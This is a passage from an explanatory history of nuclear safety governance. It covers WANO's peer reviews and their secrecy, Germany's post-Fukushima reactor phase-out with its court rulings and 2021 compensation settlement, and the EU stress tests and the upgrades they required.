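WANO's reporting system let plants learn from one another's mishaps, which Soviet plants had done poorly before Chernobyl. An operator reported an event to its regional centre, which checked that the report was clear and complete and sent it to all members. If other plants might need to act immediately, the operator could send a short notification before it knew the cause. It sent a fuller analysis once it understood the causes and consequences. Members or regional centres could also write reports comparing similar events.

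Members submitted an average of about 150 reports a year in the late 1990s, or roughly one for every three reactors, so most reactors must have had no reports in a typical year. It seems unlikely that most of those had nothing worth reporting. By 2003, WANO described a steady increase in reports.

Vince Madden, the director of the London centre, said in 1998 that paperwork overwhelmed most of the engineers who had to read the reports. That August, WANO published the first of its Significant Operating Experience Reports, which analyse a serious event or a worrying trend and recommend what other plants should do. According to the World Nuclear Association, these recommendations carry the same force as those from a peer review, so plants could ignore them.

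The system also depended on companies that increasingly competed with one another as governments opened their electricity markets. In 1998, Madden saw no sign that members were holding back, which he attributed to their "shared vulnerability". All of them had agreed to share performance figures for each plant with one another. By 2003, WANO's general meeting was discussing cost-cutting as a threat to safety and overconfidence as a reason plants might stop learning from others.

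### What WANO could not do

WANO had no legal power over any plant, so it could not fine an operator, suspend its licence or close its reactors. Membership was voluntary. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky of WANO says peer pressure and collective responsibility are a large part of how the association works.

Before 2011, WANO's peer reviews covered how staff ran a plant but not its design or location. If a team had visited Chernobyl in 1985, it might well have criticised how the staff worked, but the flawed control rods would have been outside its task. Like every other plant, Fukushima Daiichi had hosted a review by the end of 2009, but its seawalls were also outside the reviewers' task. Outside the reviews, members could still warn one another of design faults through WANO's reporting system, and in the late 1990s a small advisory team helped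 one plant with its reactor engineering and core design.

WANO's reviews were easier to accept because they left out design, and changes to a plant's structure are often expensive. Owners have the most reason to avoid these changes when much of the benefit goes to other operators. Better working practices are more likely to pay for themselves. Nuclear Engineering International cites American data in which plants with low costs also tended to have outstanding safety records. The data came from the industry's own trade association, and well-run companies may do well at both without one causing the other. But if good practice does save money, WANO was often asking owners to do things that were already in their interest.

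Governments did not fill the gap. In 1986 they agreed two conventions through the IAEA, on early notification of a nuclear accident and on assistance after one. Hungary's delegate to a special session that year said his government would sign both but called them merely a first step, according to the IAEA's record. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. In the IAEA's *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, a speech to WANO's members in Paris, the agency's head said WANO's example had contributed to the convention's system of reviews between governments. He said the IAEA had powers to inspect for nuclear weapons work, because a state might want a bomb, but none to inspect for safety, because governments had assumed that every operator and state would want to avoid an accident.

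### The argument over secrecy

WANO defends its secrecy by saying that people speak more freely when the public and the authorities are not listening. Engkvist says that plants could not discuss their weaknesses openly if the results became public at home or led their regulator to interfere. A newspaper might also mistake a critical report for evidence that a plant had broken the rules. Engkvist explains that reviewers compare a plant with the best practice in the industry, so they can criticise it even if it has followed every rule.

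The IAEA's reviews offer some support for this view. Since 1982 the agency has sent teams to plants when governments ask, and these teams work much as WANO's do. But governments agree to the visits officially, and the results often become public. Wahlström and colleagues say the reports are often quite diplomatic as a result. They believe WANO's confidential reviews can be more open, and therefore more useful to the plant.

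Secrecy also protects a plant that ignores its report. Neighbouring governments, lenders and local residents cannot press for a repair if they do not know that anyone recommended it. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the reviews. Wahlström and colleagues point out that peer reviews could increase public confidence only if people could find out how the teams work and how plants respond to the results. They also see a danger in using reviews to increase confidence, since a plant trying to reassure the public has less reason to discuss its problems.

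Two cases weaken the claim that a frank review has to be secret. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, had all its nuclear plants reviewed in the 1990s and published the full text. The findings were serious enough that it shut several plants for extended periods. After a safety incident at the Barsebäck plant in 1992, Sweden's main nuclear companies commissioned two reviews under senior officials, and those reports were also public. The companies chose these reviews themselves, though, and a company that volunteers for public criticism is probably unusual.

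WANO could have kept its reports from the public but shared them with someone who could put pressure on the plant. INPO had already shown that this could work within one country.

### Why INPO had more influence

INPO did not publish its findings either, but it could put pressure on a plant's owner. If a plant was slow to act on a finding, INPO took the matter to its governing body, made up of the chief executives of all the American nuclear companies. It also gave every plant one of four grades, which directly affected what the plant paid for insurance. INPO had the backing of a single national regulator that could take away a licence. The World Nuclear Association adds that American plants also drew on a strong safety culture from the US Navy.

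WANO could confront a company's board, but its members answered to dozens of regulators under different laws. It had no grade that could raise a plant's insurance costs, and it added a numerical rating to its reviews only later (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

The link to insurance matters because a lower premium can make a repair worth its cost to the owner. Peer pressure can lead to the same repair only if the owner cares enough about what other companies think. An American chief executive had to face the heads of the other American nuclear companies, while a plant manager in another country might see a WANO team once in several years.

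Governments considered giving operators in different countries a shared financial stake in accidents. While revising an international treaty on nuclear liability in the 1990s, they discussed a fund that operators would collectively pay into to compensate victims. They dropped the proposal, though American operators had been under a similar domestic arrangement since 1975.

American plants improved greatly during INPO's first three decades. In 2010 its chief executive told a US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the typical plant had produced 63 percent of its maximum output in the early 1980s and now produced 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from seven a year to none, and workers' collective radiation exposure to about a sixth. He called self-regulation one factor in the improvement, a reasonable claim, although he had an interest in making it. The regulator was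 also demanding changes, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

WANO's effect is even harder to measure. Its members' safety and performance figures improved during the 1990s, but Madden said WANO was not solely responsible. Practically every operator belonged to it, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with.

Even INPO's stronger methods could fail. In 2003 WANO sent its members a report on Davis-Besse, an American plant where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated. A manager at Britain's Sizewell B plant discussed this and other recent events in the same issue of the magazine that celebrated the 200th review. He wrote that the more serious events had generally happened at plants with long records of good performance. Warning signs had usually been there, he said, but senior managers had missed or overlooked them.

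## 2011 to 2023: Germany closes its reactors after Fukushima

At the start of 2011 Germany had 17 working reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. After the Fukushima accident the government kept eight out of service. Parliament then closed those eight permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, although an official review had found German plants sound. The last three stopped in April 2023. The owners went to court and eventually settled for about 2.43 billion euros, a small part of what they had asked for. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, and had postponed the exit only three months before the accident. How much Fukushima cost the operators therefore depends on whether one compares the outcome with the 2002 law or with the law that postponed the exit.

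### A phase-out agreed, then postponed

In June 2000 the governing Social Democrats and Greens reached a compromise with the electricity companies. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* (2024), the companies accepted a limit on how long their reactors could run, and the government promised to protect them from political interference in the meantime. The industry had wanted an average reactor life of 35 years and settled for 32. Parliament wrote the compromise into law in April 2002, in an act that also banned new plants.

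The law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, and a reactor had to close once it reached its limit. An owner could transfer an old reactor's remaining allowance to a newer one. Because the law set no closing dates, an idle reactor kept its allowance for later. Two of the least profitable plants, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005.

The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, who formed a government in 2009, wanted nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy. In the autumn of 2010 they let reactors built before 1980 run for another eight years and newer ones for another 14. In return, the operators had to pay a tax on reactor fuel, worth about 2.3 billion euros a year for six years, and contribute several hundred million euros a year towards renewable energy and repairs to a waste store. The extension took effect on 14 December 2010. It allowed the operators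 to generate another 1,804 terawatt-hours, almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowances. Germany's 17 reactors produced 133 terawatt-hours in 2010.

### From the moratorium to the last closure

On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months while experts checked every plant. She also ordered the seven reactors that had started up by 1980 to shut down. The government included an eighth, Krümmel, which dated from 1984 but was already out of service. The World Nuclear Association notes that the choice was not based on any safety assessment.

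Public opinion was already hostile to the extension. DW's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained* (2017) reports that within days of the earthquake more than 40,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, to a nearby nuclear plant. On 27 March the Greens won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for more than fifty years, and they formed a coalition with the Social Democrats. The state owned almost half of EnBW, the operator of two of the stopped reactors, so an anti-nuclear government now had a large stake in a nuclear company. The moratorium came before the vote, so the result cannot have caused it, though fear of losing the state may have. After the vote, restarting the old reactors would have been politically much harder.

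That spring, the Reactor Safety Commission reported on the plants, and an ethics commission advising the government on whether to keep using nuclear energy concluded that Germany could give it up within a decade. On 30 May the government decided to close every reactor by 2022, and a month later the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, agreed by 513 votes to 79. According to DW, the Left was the only party to vote against, and it wanted a faster exit, so no party voted to keep the extension that parliament had passed eight months earlier.

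The new law took effect on 6 August 2011. It cancelled the extension, restored the 2002 limits on how much electricity each reactor could generate and, for the first time, added fixed closing dates. The eight reactors that were already off could not restart. Of the other nine, one had to close in 2015, one in 2017, one in 2019, three by the end of 2021 and three by the end of 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closure of the last three reactors by only three and a half months. Gas supplies had fallen, and in October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided to keep Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 running until mid-April 2023. The Free Democrats, who were part of his coalition, wanted to order new fuel and keep the reactors running into 2024.

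### What the engineers found

In the weeks after the accident, the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the federal environment ministry, examined how all 17 reactors would cope with natural disasters, a station blackout, a cooling system failure, and man-made events such as a plane crash. In May it reported that all of them were basically sound and safe, according to the World Nuclear Association, which speaks for the industry.

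*After Fukushima*, a summary by BASE, Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety, gives a similar account of the tests that followed. It says the German report for the European stress test found the plants highly robust because of their original design and later improvements. The report also found that emergency preparedness could be improved, and regulators followed this up. The technical standards needed only minor changes because Germany had already dealt with many of the same issues after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

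After Chernobyl, Western operators could point out that they did not run that kind of reactor. They could not say this in 2011, because Fukushima was the first accident that severe in a Western-designed reactor cooled by ordinary water. German operators instead had to argue that their plants were better protected than the Japanese ones. The official reviews largely supported them, but the government still closed the plants.

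The government based its bill on a reassessment of the risks of nuclear energy after the events in Japan, and ministers did not claim to have found a fault. The operators called this irrational, because the same government had judged the same risks acceptable for another 12 years only a few months before. Their complaint led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, which accepted that the government had reversed its view of the same risks but did not find this irrational. The judges saw no need for a new finding about the dangers of German plants. They reasoned that a reactor accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, and that whether to accept such a risk is a political decision that depends heavily on public acceptance, so parliament may change its mind when an accident abroad makes people more afraid.

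The court cautioned that a change in public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys investments made in good faith. The judges thought it did here, because closing reactors years earlier reduces the risk to people's lives and health, even if that risk was already known. An operator in this position cannot win by proving that its plant is as safe as it was before the accident, because the government can close the plant without disputing that.

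### Did Fukushima cause the phase-out?

Measured against the law in force on 10 March 2011, German operators lost 1,804 terawatt-hours of permitted output because of Fukushima, or about 12 years of production at each plant. The chancellor and the coalition had not changed, and there had been no federal election and no discovery about German reactors. It is hard to see what other than the accident could have changed the policy in three days.

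The new law differed much less from the 2002 law than from the extension it cancelled. According to *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011), nuclear power would have ended between 2022 and 2025 under the old rations, and the new law set the end for 2022. But the fixed dates prevented Vattenfall and RWE from using all the rations they had received in 2002. The Federal Constitutional Court put the unusable amount at about 46 terawatt-hours for Vattenfall and between 36 and 42 for RWE, which together is about a twentieth of the cancelled extension.

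Even without an accident, the operators could not have counted on the extra 12 years, because the next government could have reversed the extension. Germany's anti-nuclear movement dates from the early 1970s, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn and Hannover in 1979 after Three Mile Island. BASE observes that the 2002 phase-out lacked a lasting political consensus, and the extension lacked one too.

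The old law helps explain why Germany could move so quickly. It already set out how to wind down the industry, and the Social Democrats and Greens, who had written it and were now in opposition, voted for the new law too. But nothing suggests that Merkel's government would have cancelled its own extension without Fukushima. The accident ended the operators' best chance of escaping the phase-out they already faced.

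### What investors expected

Share prices offer a rough measure of what investors thought the accident would cost. Betzer and colleagues studied the three German operators with listed shares, E.ON, RWE and EnBW. The fourth, Vattenfall, belongs to the Swedish state. For each company they used 200 earlier trading days to estimate how its shares normally move with the market, and then calculated the part of each day's return that the market does not explain:

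abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's usual drift. On 14 March, the first trading day after the earthquake, the three companies' average abnormal return was −3.27 percent, and their combined market value fell by 4.4 billion euros. After 20 trading days, the cumulative average abnormal return was −3.50 percent. By then, shares in 35 German renewable energy companies had gained 17.89 percent.

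*The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) used just over three years of earlier prices and also allowed for each company's size and book value relative to market value. It left out EnBW because only about 1 percent of the company's shares traded freely. Abnormal returns for E.ON and RWE averaged −4.7 percent on 14 March and −6.4 percent by the end of that week, though the weekly figure is only weakly significant. There was no significant change over the next four weeks.

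Both studies also cover utilities in other countries. The figures are total abnormal returns in percent.

| Country | Betzer and colleagues, 20 trading days from 14 March | Ferstl and colleagues, 14 to 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −3.50 | −6.4 |
| France | −5.56 | −6.3 |
| Switzerland | −15.98 | not studied |
| Italy | −0.92 | not studied |
| Austria | +15.68 | not studied |
| Japan | not studied | −9.9 |
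| United States | no effect | −3.2 (not significant) |

Betzer and colleagues conclude in their 2013 published version, *How policy changes affect shareholder wealth*, that the policy reaction moved these shares and the disaster itself did not. The American and Swiss results support this conclusion, because the US government did not reconsider its policy, while the Swiss government halted plans for three new reactors on 14 March.

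The timing makes this conclusion less secure. Merkel announced the moratorium at 4:05 p.m., after investors had spent most of the trading day reacting to a weekend of explosions and meltdown warnings. French shares also fell that day, by 2.11 percent, although France did not change its policy. The larger French loss over 20 days may have another cause. Ferstl and colleagues found that shares in EDF, the main French operator, fell sharply on 5 and 6 April, most likely because of a government announcement about electricity prices. They excluded those two days, but Betzer and colleagues included them. The national figures also rest on few companies, with 13 utilities covering all of Europe outside Germany.

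A fall of 3 to 6 percent seems small for companies that were about to lose 12 years of output at each plant. But both studies stop in April, weeks before the decision of 30 May, so investors may still have expected most of the reactors to restart. They may also never have trusted the extension to last, or they may have expected the remaining power stations to earn more once electricity became scarcer. The Austrian gain fits this last explanation, because Austrian companies had no reactors to lose and expected higher prices after the German shutdowns.

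In Japan, much of the average loss came from TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant. The other utilities' abnormal return in the first week was −3.0 percent. *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices*, a study of those other utilities, found that shares in companies with nuclear plants fell more than shares in companies without any. Investors did not seem to care whether a company used the same type of reactor as Fukushima Daiichi, which suggests they feared a change in national policy more than a shared design flaw.

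The effect of an accident on other operators' share prices also varies from one accident to the next. Earlier research reviewed by Ferstl and colleagues found that American utility shares fell significantly after Chernobyl, and that companies with nuclear plants tended to lose more. Investors in the United States hardly reacted to Fukushima, even though its reactors were more like American ones than Chernobyl's were.

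### The order to stop Biblis

The operators first won in court over how the federal government had carried out the moratorium. On its instructions, the state of Hesse had ordered RWE to stop both reactors at its Biblis plant. In February 2013 Hesse's administrative court found the order unlawful because the state had not heard the company first or properly justified the decision. Germany's highest administrative court confirmed this in January 2014.

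According to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*, RWE then claimed 235 million euros for the three lost months, E.ON 380 million and EnBW 260 million. The World Nuclear Association reports that RWE won its 235 million euros and that Hesse appealed. E.ON and EnBW lost their cases in 2016 because they had not immediately used every legal means to fight the shutdown. Suing the government to keep an old reactor running can't have looked attractive in March 2011, when the whole country was watching Fukushima.

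These cases concerned only three months of lost output. By August 2011 a law had replaced the moratorium, and courts could not overturn that law just because the operators had not been given a hearing.

### What the constitution protected

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Clean Energy Wire, the operators could have claimed more than 15 billion euros if they had won outright, and E.ON alone was seeking about 8 billion. EnBW supported the others but did not file a complaint. Public bodies in Baden-Württemberg owned over 90 percent of it, and companies that the German state controls cannot normally claim constitutional rights against the state. The judges made an exception for Vattenfall because a company owned by Sweden has no power over anyone in Germany and would otherwise have had no protection against the German parliament.

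In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It ruled that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, because the state had restricted how the companies could use their property without acquiring any of it. The companies were therefore not automatically entitled to compensation, which the German constitution always requires for an expropriation but only sometimes for a restriction.

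The companies got no compensation for the 1,804 terawatt-hours of the 2010 extension. The judges regarded the extension as a political gift that the operators had not earned, and thought three months was too short for anyone to build a business on it. But parliament did have to provide some compensation for money that a company had spent on its plants because of the extension.

The rations of 2002 had much stronger protection, because the operators had received them in exchange for giving up licences with no time limit. The operators therefore had to be able to use their rations or get something in return. E.ON and EnBW could easily use theirs. Their remaining reactors had enough running time to use up the whole ration and, by the court's estimate, to generate at least another 35 terawatt-hours at E.ON and 9 at EnBW. RWE and Vattenfall did not have enough running time to use up their rations.

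RWE's problem began with Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had not run since 1988 because of a dispute over its licence. In the 2000 compromise, RWE dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate in exchange for a ration of electricity that it could generate at its other plants.

RWE still had 99 terawatt-hours of this ration left when the 2011 law took effect, and its working reactors could use only about half of that before their closing dates.

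Vattenfall's problem was Krümmel, a reactor it owned jointly with E.ON. Krümmel had barely run since 2007 and still had 88 terawatt-hours left of the output the 2002 law allowed it, more than any other German reactor in the first group to close. The 2011 law shut it after 27 years, while every other plant got about 32 or more. Vattenfall had no other reactor with much spare running time to use up that allowance. The judges rejected the objection that Vattenfall was to blame for the long stoppage, because the 2002 law gave owners no reason to hurry. They also saw no good reason for closing Krümmel with the oldest reactors.

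RWE and Vattenfall could have sold their surplus only to the two companies that had room for it. Because there were only two buyers, and E.ON was by far the larger, they could largely set the price. The court therefore counted only what each company could use itself.

### The fuel tax

When the government cancelled the extension, it kept the fuel tax that the operators had accepted in exchange for the extension. The operators paid it until 2016. E.ON closed its Grafenrheinfeld reactor in June 2015, about six months early, because the tax made one last refuelling unprofitable.

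The operators challenged the tax from 2011. A tax court in Hamburg sided with them three times between 2011 and 2014, but in 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that it did not breach EU law. In June 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the tax void. The World Nuclear Association puts the refund at about 6.3 billion euros plus interest, including 2.8 billion for E.ON, 1.7 billion for RWE and 1.44 billion for EnBW. The list does not include Vattenfall, whose two plants did not operate while the tax was in force.

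The refund was more than twice as large as the later settlement, but it returned money that the state should never have collected. The operators would have been entitled to it even if the Fukushima accident had never happened, so it was not compensation for closing reactors.

### The settlement of 2021

Because Vattenfall was a foreign company, it could also sue Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in other member countries against political risks. It brought a case in 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes in Washington, asking for 4.7 billion euros. E.ON and RWE could not use the treaty against their own government.

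Parliament meanwhile passed a compensation law in 2018 to carry out the 2016 judgment. According to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, the companies would have learned the exact amount only in 2023. In 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate even if it had. The government then negotiated while the arbitration was still open and a third attempt at legislation was due.

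In March 2021 all four companies agreed to drop their cases over the 2011 law, including the arbitration. The environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, divides the payments into two parts, with figures in millions of euros.

| Company | For electricity it could no longer produce | For investments made because of the extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
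| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

The shares differ so much because they are based on the 2016 judgment, not on the number of reactors each company lost. About 94 percent of the money went to the two companies that could not use up their old rations, which were paid 33.22 euros for each unused megawatt-hour. RWE was paid for 25.9 terawatt-hours from Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor whose closure was unrelated to Fukushima. E.ON lost two reactors of its own in 2011 and its half of Krümmel, but its other reactors could use up its ration, so it received only a small amount for wasted investments.

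E.ON got more from the settlement than its 42.5 million euros. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) reproduces the contract, which let E.ON use its half of Krümmel's ration free of charge and refunded what its plants had already paid the Krümmel company for such transfers. E.ON then bought another 13 terawatt-hours from Vattenfall at 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour, which was the most E.ON would pay and the least Vattenfall would accept. The government made up the difference between that price and 33.22 euros. The sale showed that the judges had been right to worry about a market with so few buyers.

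Vattenfall received about 1.6 billion euros, including 181 million from E.ON. This was a third of what it had sought in arbitration in Washington. Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, said the price was well below both what the companies had expected and the sum at stake in the arbitration, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The German branch of Friends of the Earth welcomed the agreement but thought the companies had received far too much.

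The settlement came to roughly a sixth of the 15 billion euros that the operators might have claimed. Most of the difference is the value of the cancelled extension. Compensating the operators at the settlement's rate for the 1,804 terawatt-hours the extension had allowed would have cost the government about 60 billion euros. That figure overstates their loss, because they would have earned the money over many years and at unpredictable prices. None of these sums includes the phase-out's wider cost to society. Economists have put that at billions of euros a year, mostly from deaths linked to pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost output.

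## 2011 to 2026: the European stress tests and what they made operators build

Most nuclear operators in the European Union (EU) kept their reactors after Fukushima, but they had to pay to strengthen them. In the EU's stress tests of 2011 and 2012, operators and regulators in 17 countries reassessed plants against disasters worse than the designers had planned for. No regulator found a technical reason to close a plant, but practically every plant needed upgrades, which the European Commission expected to cost 10 to 25 billion euros in total. Some of that money was for protection that the industry had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl but many plants still lacked.

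### The request and the argument over scope

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the earthquake in Japan, the EU's heads of government asked for a review of every nuclear plant in the EU. They left the design of the tests to the Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national regulators. National authorities would carry out the assessments, experts from other countries would check them, and the results would be public.

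According to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), countries took part voluntarily because each is legally responsible for its own nuclear safety. The Commission had no power to judge whether a plant should close, but national regulators could use the results to require changes that operators would have to pay for.

WENRA, an association of Western European regulators, drafted the specifications in April, and ENSREG and the Commission agreed on them on 24 May. Much of the argument over scope was about deliberate attacks. The stress tests covered natural disasters and equipment failures, while a separate group of government security experts considered terrorism. That group compared how countries protected their plants but did not examine any individual plant. At a Commission seminar in September 2012, experts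 defended the separation, arguing that security authorities have different responsibilities and cannot be as open with the public.

Neither of the two exercises fully covered aircraft crashes. Operators had to work out what would happen if a plant lost its power and cooling for any reason, but they did not have to analyse a crash itself. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia added aircraft crashes to their national tests.

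Campaigners also wanted the tests to cover emergency plans for people living near the plants. In the EU, 111 reactors were at plants with more than 100,000 people within 30 kilometres. ENSREG's reviewers acknowledged strong public demand to include the plans but said this was outside their mandate, and the Commission started a separate study.

### Three rounds of checking

Operators began assessing their own plants in June 2011 and submitted their reports by 31 October. National regulators reviewed these reports, added requirements and each submitted a national report by 31 December. The 17 countries that took part were the 14 EU members with working nuclear plants, Lithuania, which was dismantling its Ignalina plant, and two neighbours, Switzerland and Ukraine.

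The peer review began in January 2012. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries, most of them experienced regulators, read the national reports and sent over 2,000 written questions, according to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012). In February they met for two weeks in Luxembourg, where each country's regulator had to answer questions from three groups of experts. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant of their own choosing. Nobody could review their own country. The national regulator could comment on the team's draft, but the team had the final say.

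The European reviews dealt mainly with a plant's equipment and location, and ENSREG published the findings on every country, whereas WANO's reviews covered how staff ran a plant and were confidential. Regulators had to defend their work to foreign colleagues and then in public, so they had more reason to follow up a weakness than a plant manager with a confidential report.

ENSREG and the Commission adopted the joint report on 26 April 2012, according to *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests* (2012) by ASN, then the French nuclear regulator. The Commission sent its own conclusions to the EU's governments and parliament on 4 October.

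Accounts of the tests differ on how many reactors they covered. The Commission counted 132 reactors operating in the EU in October 2012. Adding the 13 that had closed since the tests began, presumably including the eight that Germany shut in 2011, gives 145. Ukraine's 15 reactors and Switzerland's five bring the total to 165. Some accounts give 134, which matches none of these counts.

### What the operators had to work out

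Every nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of conditions that its designers had to prove it could withstand. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi far exceeded that plant's design basis. In the stress tests, operators therefore assessed what would happen to their plants in conditions beyond the design basis, and how much worse those conditions could get before the fuel was in danger.

The reviewers judged plants against earthquakes and floods expected only once in 10,000 years. Some plants fell short of this standard. The Tihange plant in Belgium was protected only against a flood expected once in 400 years, according to the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012). Its owner planned new defences to meet the 10,000-year standard.

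Operators also had to imagine the water rising step by step above the design-basis level until something important failed. If the water reaches the doorway of a room full of generators, a few more centimetres could cut off the plant's backup power. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, because a slightly worse flood has a much worse result. Once the operator knows the water level at which this happens, the remedy may be as simple as a higher doorway or a temporary barrier.

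Only a few countries tested for floods in this way. Many argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too unlikely to consider. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries stated that a margin existed without using either of the two established methods to measure it. ENSREG suggested that the short deadline and the lack of an agreed method might explain these gaps. They were still a serious weakness in a test prompted by Fukushima, where TEPCO had not yet acted on its own flood calculations.

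All the countries concluded that a tsunami was either no realistic threat to their plants or no worse than other floods they had already planned for. Most of what European operators later bought therefore protected against the effects the tsunami had at Fukushima, which other events could also cause, rather than against a tsunami itself.

Two of these consequences were a station blackout and the loss of the ultimate heat sink (the river, lake, sea or air that finally absorbs a plant's heat). Operators had to assume that each had happened alone and then that both had happened together, however unlikely that seemed. They also had to describe how staff would manage a severe accident, in which fuel has begun to melt. Staff might have to prevent a hydrogen explosion or release pressure from the containment, possibly at several reactors at once and with the roads to the plant destroyed.

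### How long a plant could last without power

The stress tests measured the margin in a station blackout as the time before the fuel starts to overheat. ENSREG's figures are for the case where staff take no countermeasures.

| Type or condition of reactor | Time before the fuel overheats |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1 to 3 hours |
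| Large pressurised water reactor at power | 1 to 4 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |

With countermeasures, many plants could last for days, and some can supply cooling water with diesel-driven pumps for more than 72 hours. But such pumps usually depend on other equipment or supplies, so the margin lasts only until the first of these fails or runs out.

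A boiling water reactor may have a pump that runs on steam from the reactor. ENSREG reports that pumps of this kind have enough water for more than 20 hours. Staff still need direct current from batteries to operate valves and read their instruments, and plant batteries are typically designed to last one to three hours. If the batteries last three hours and staff need five to bring in and connect a mobile generator, the plant has plenty of water but goes two hours without reliable controls, so its margin is minus two hours. If staff switch off less important equipment and stretch the batteries to eight hours, the margin becomes plus three hours.

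The five hours are invented, but some plants did report that they could stretch their batteries to as much as 20 hours by shedding other loads. Others found in tests that their batteries lasted six to nine hours instead of the one to three in the design. A flood can still knock out batteries, whatever their capacity, as it did at two of the Fukushima reactors.

The shortest margins were at Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden. These boiling water reactors had only electrically driven core cooling, so a full blackout would stop it at once and the fuel would begin to overheat within 30 to 40 minutes. The estimate is cautious, and several separate sources of backup power would all have to fail first. But 30 minutes leaves very little time to connect a generator after an earthquake. The Commission recommended that every reactor be able to last more than an hour without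 human intervention.

### What the reviewers found

According to the Commission, national regulators concluded that there was no technical reason to shut down any plant in Europe. ENSREG found no sign of licence violations beyond minor deviations. The tests still led to hundreds of recommendations for technical upgrades, because a plant can comply fully with its licence and be unprepared for a disaster the licence does not cover.

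After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, countries agreed on measures to protect nuclear plants, but in many cases operators had still not carried them out by 2012. Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine, for example, had no plans to install filtered containment vents, and the Czech Republic, Spain and Britain were still considering them. In Spain, only one plant with pressurised water reactors had passive recombiners, devices that remove hydrogen without needing electricity. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia had recombiners, but nobody had shown that they could cope with the hydrogen a severe accident would produce.

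Other faults were easy to miss unless someone considered damage to the whole site. The Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria had mobile emergency generators, but the reviewers wanted them better protected against a strong earthquake. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, they wanted operators to reinforce the fire brigade buildings for the same reason. At Tihange 1 in Belgium, one set of emergency generators would have had only seven and a half hours of fuel after an earthquake, because only their smaller tanks could withstand one.

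In Belgium, for example, the operator planned a new building at Doel, resistant to earthquakes and floods, to house fire engines and mobile pumps. It also planned to reinforce the river embankment there, make pumps and water tanks at the site's oldest reactors more resistant to earthquakes, and improve flood protection at Tihange. Several countries already had mobile generators before Fukushima, and most of the others decided to buy them.

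### The bill

The Commission expected the upgrades to cost between 30 million and 200 million euros per reactor, and 10 to 25 billion euros for all 132 reactors. It took these numbers from estimates by the French regulator, because France had more than a third of the EU's reactors. It noted that countries would have to confirm the figures in their national action plans.

A total of 10 to 25 billion euros for 132 reactors implies an average of 76 to 189 million per reactor. At the minimum of 30 million each, the total would be only about 4 billion, so the Commission apparently expected few operators to spend that little.

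These costs were small compared with the loss of a reactor. The average German reactor produced about 7.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010. At the 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour that Germany later paid for lost output, a 30 million euro upgrade equals about six weeks of production, and a 200 million euro upgrade about nine months. German operators lost about 12 years of output at each plant when parliament cancelled their extension. This rough comparison suggests that a decision by parliament could cost an operator far more than the upgrades required after an inspection.

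Fukushima also accounts for only part of the cost. European plants already underwent a full safety review about every ten years, and operators had identified some of the upgrades in those reviews before the accident. In many cases, regulators brought forward work that was already scheduled. Paying earlier costs an owner money, but less than paying for something entirely new.

The Commission expected new designs to need few of these changes and thought the cost of building a plant was unlikely to rise much. By that estimate, the stress tests mainly hurt companies that already had reactors, whereas Chernobyl had done the most harm to plans for new ones.

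### What France required

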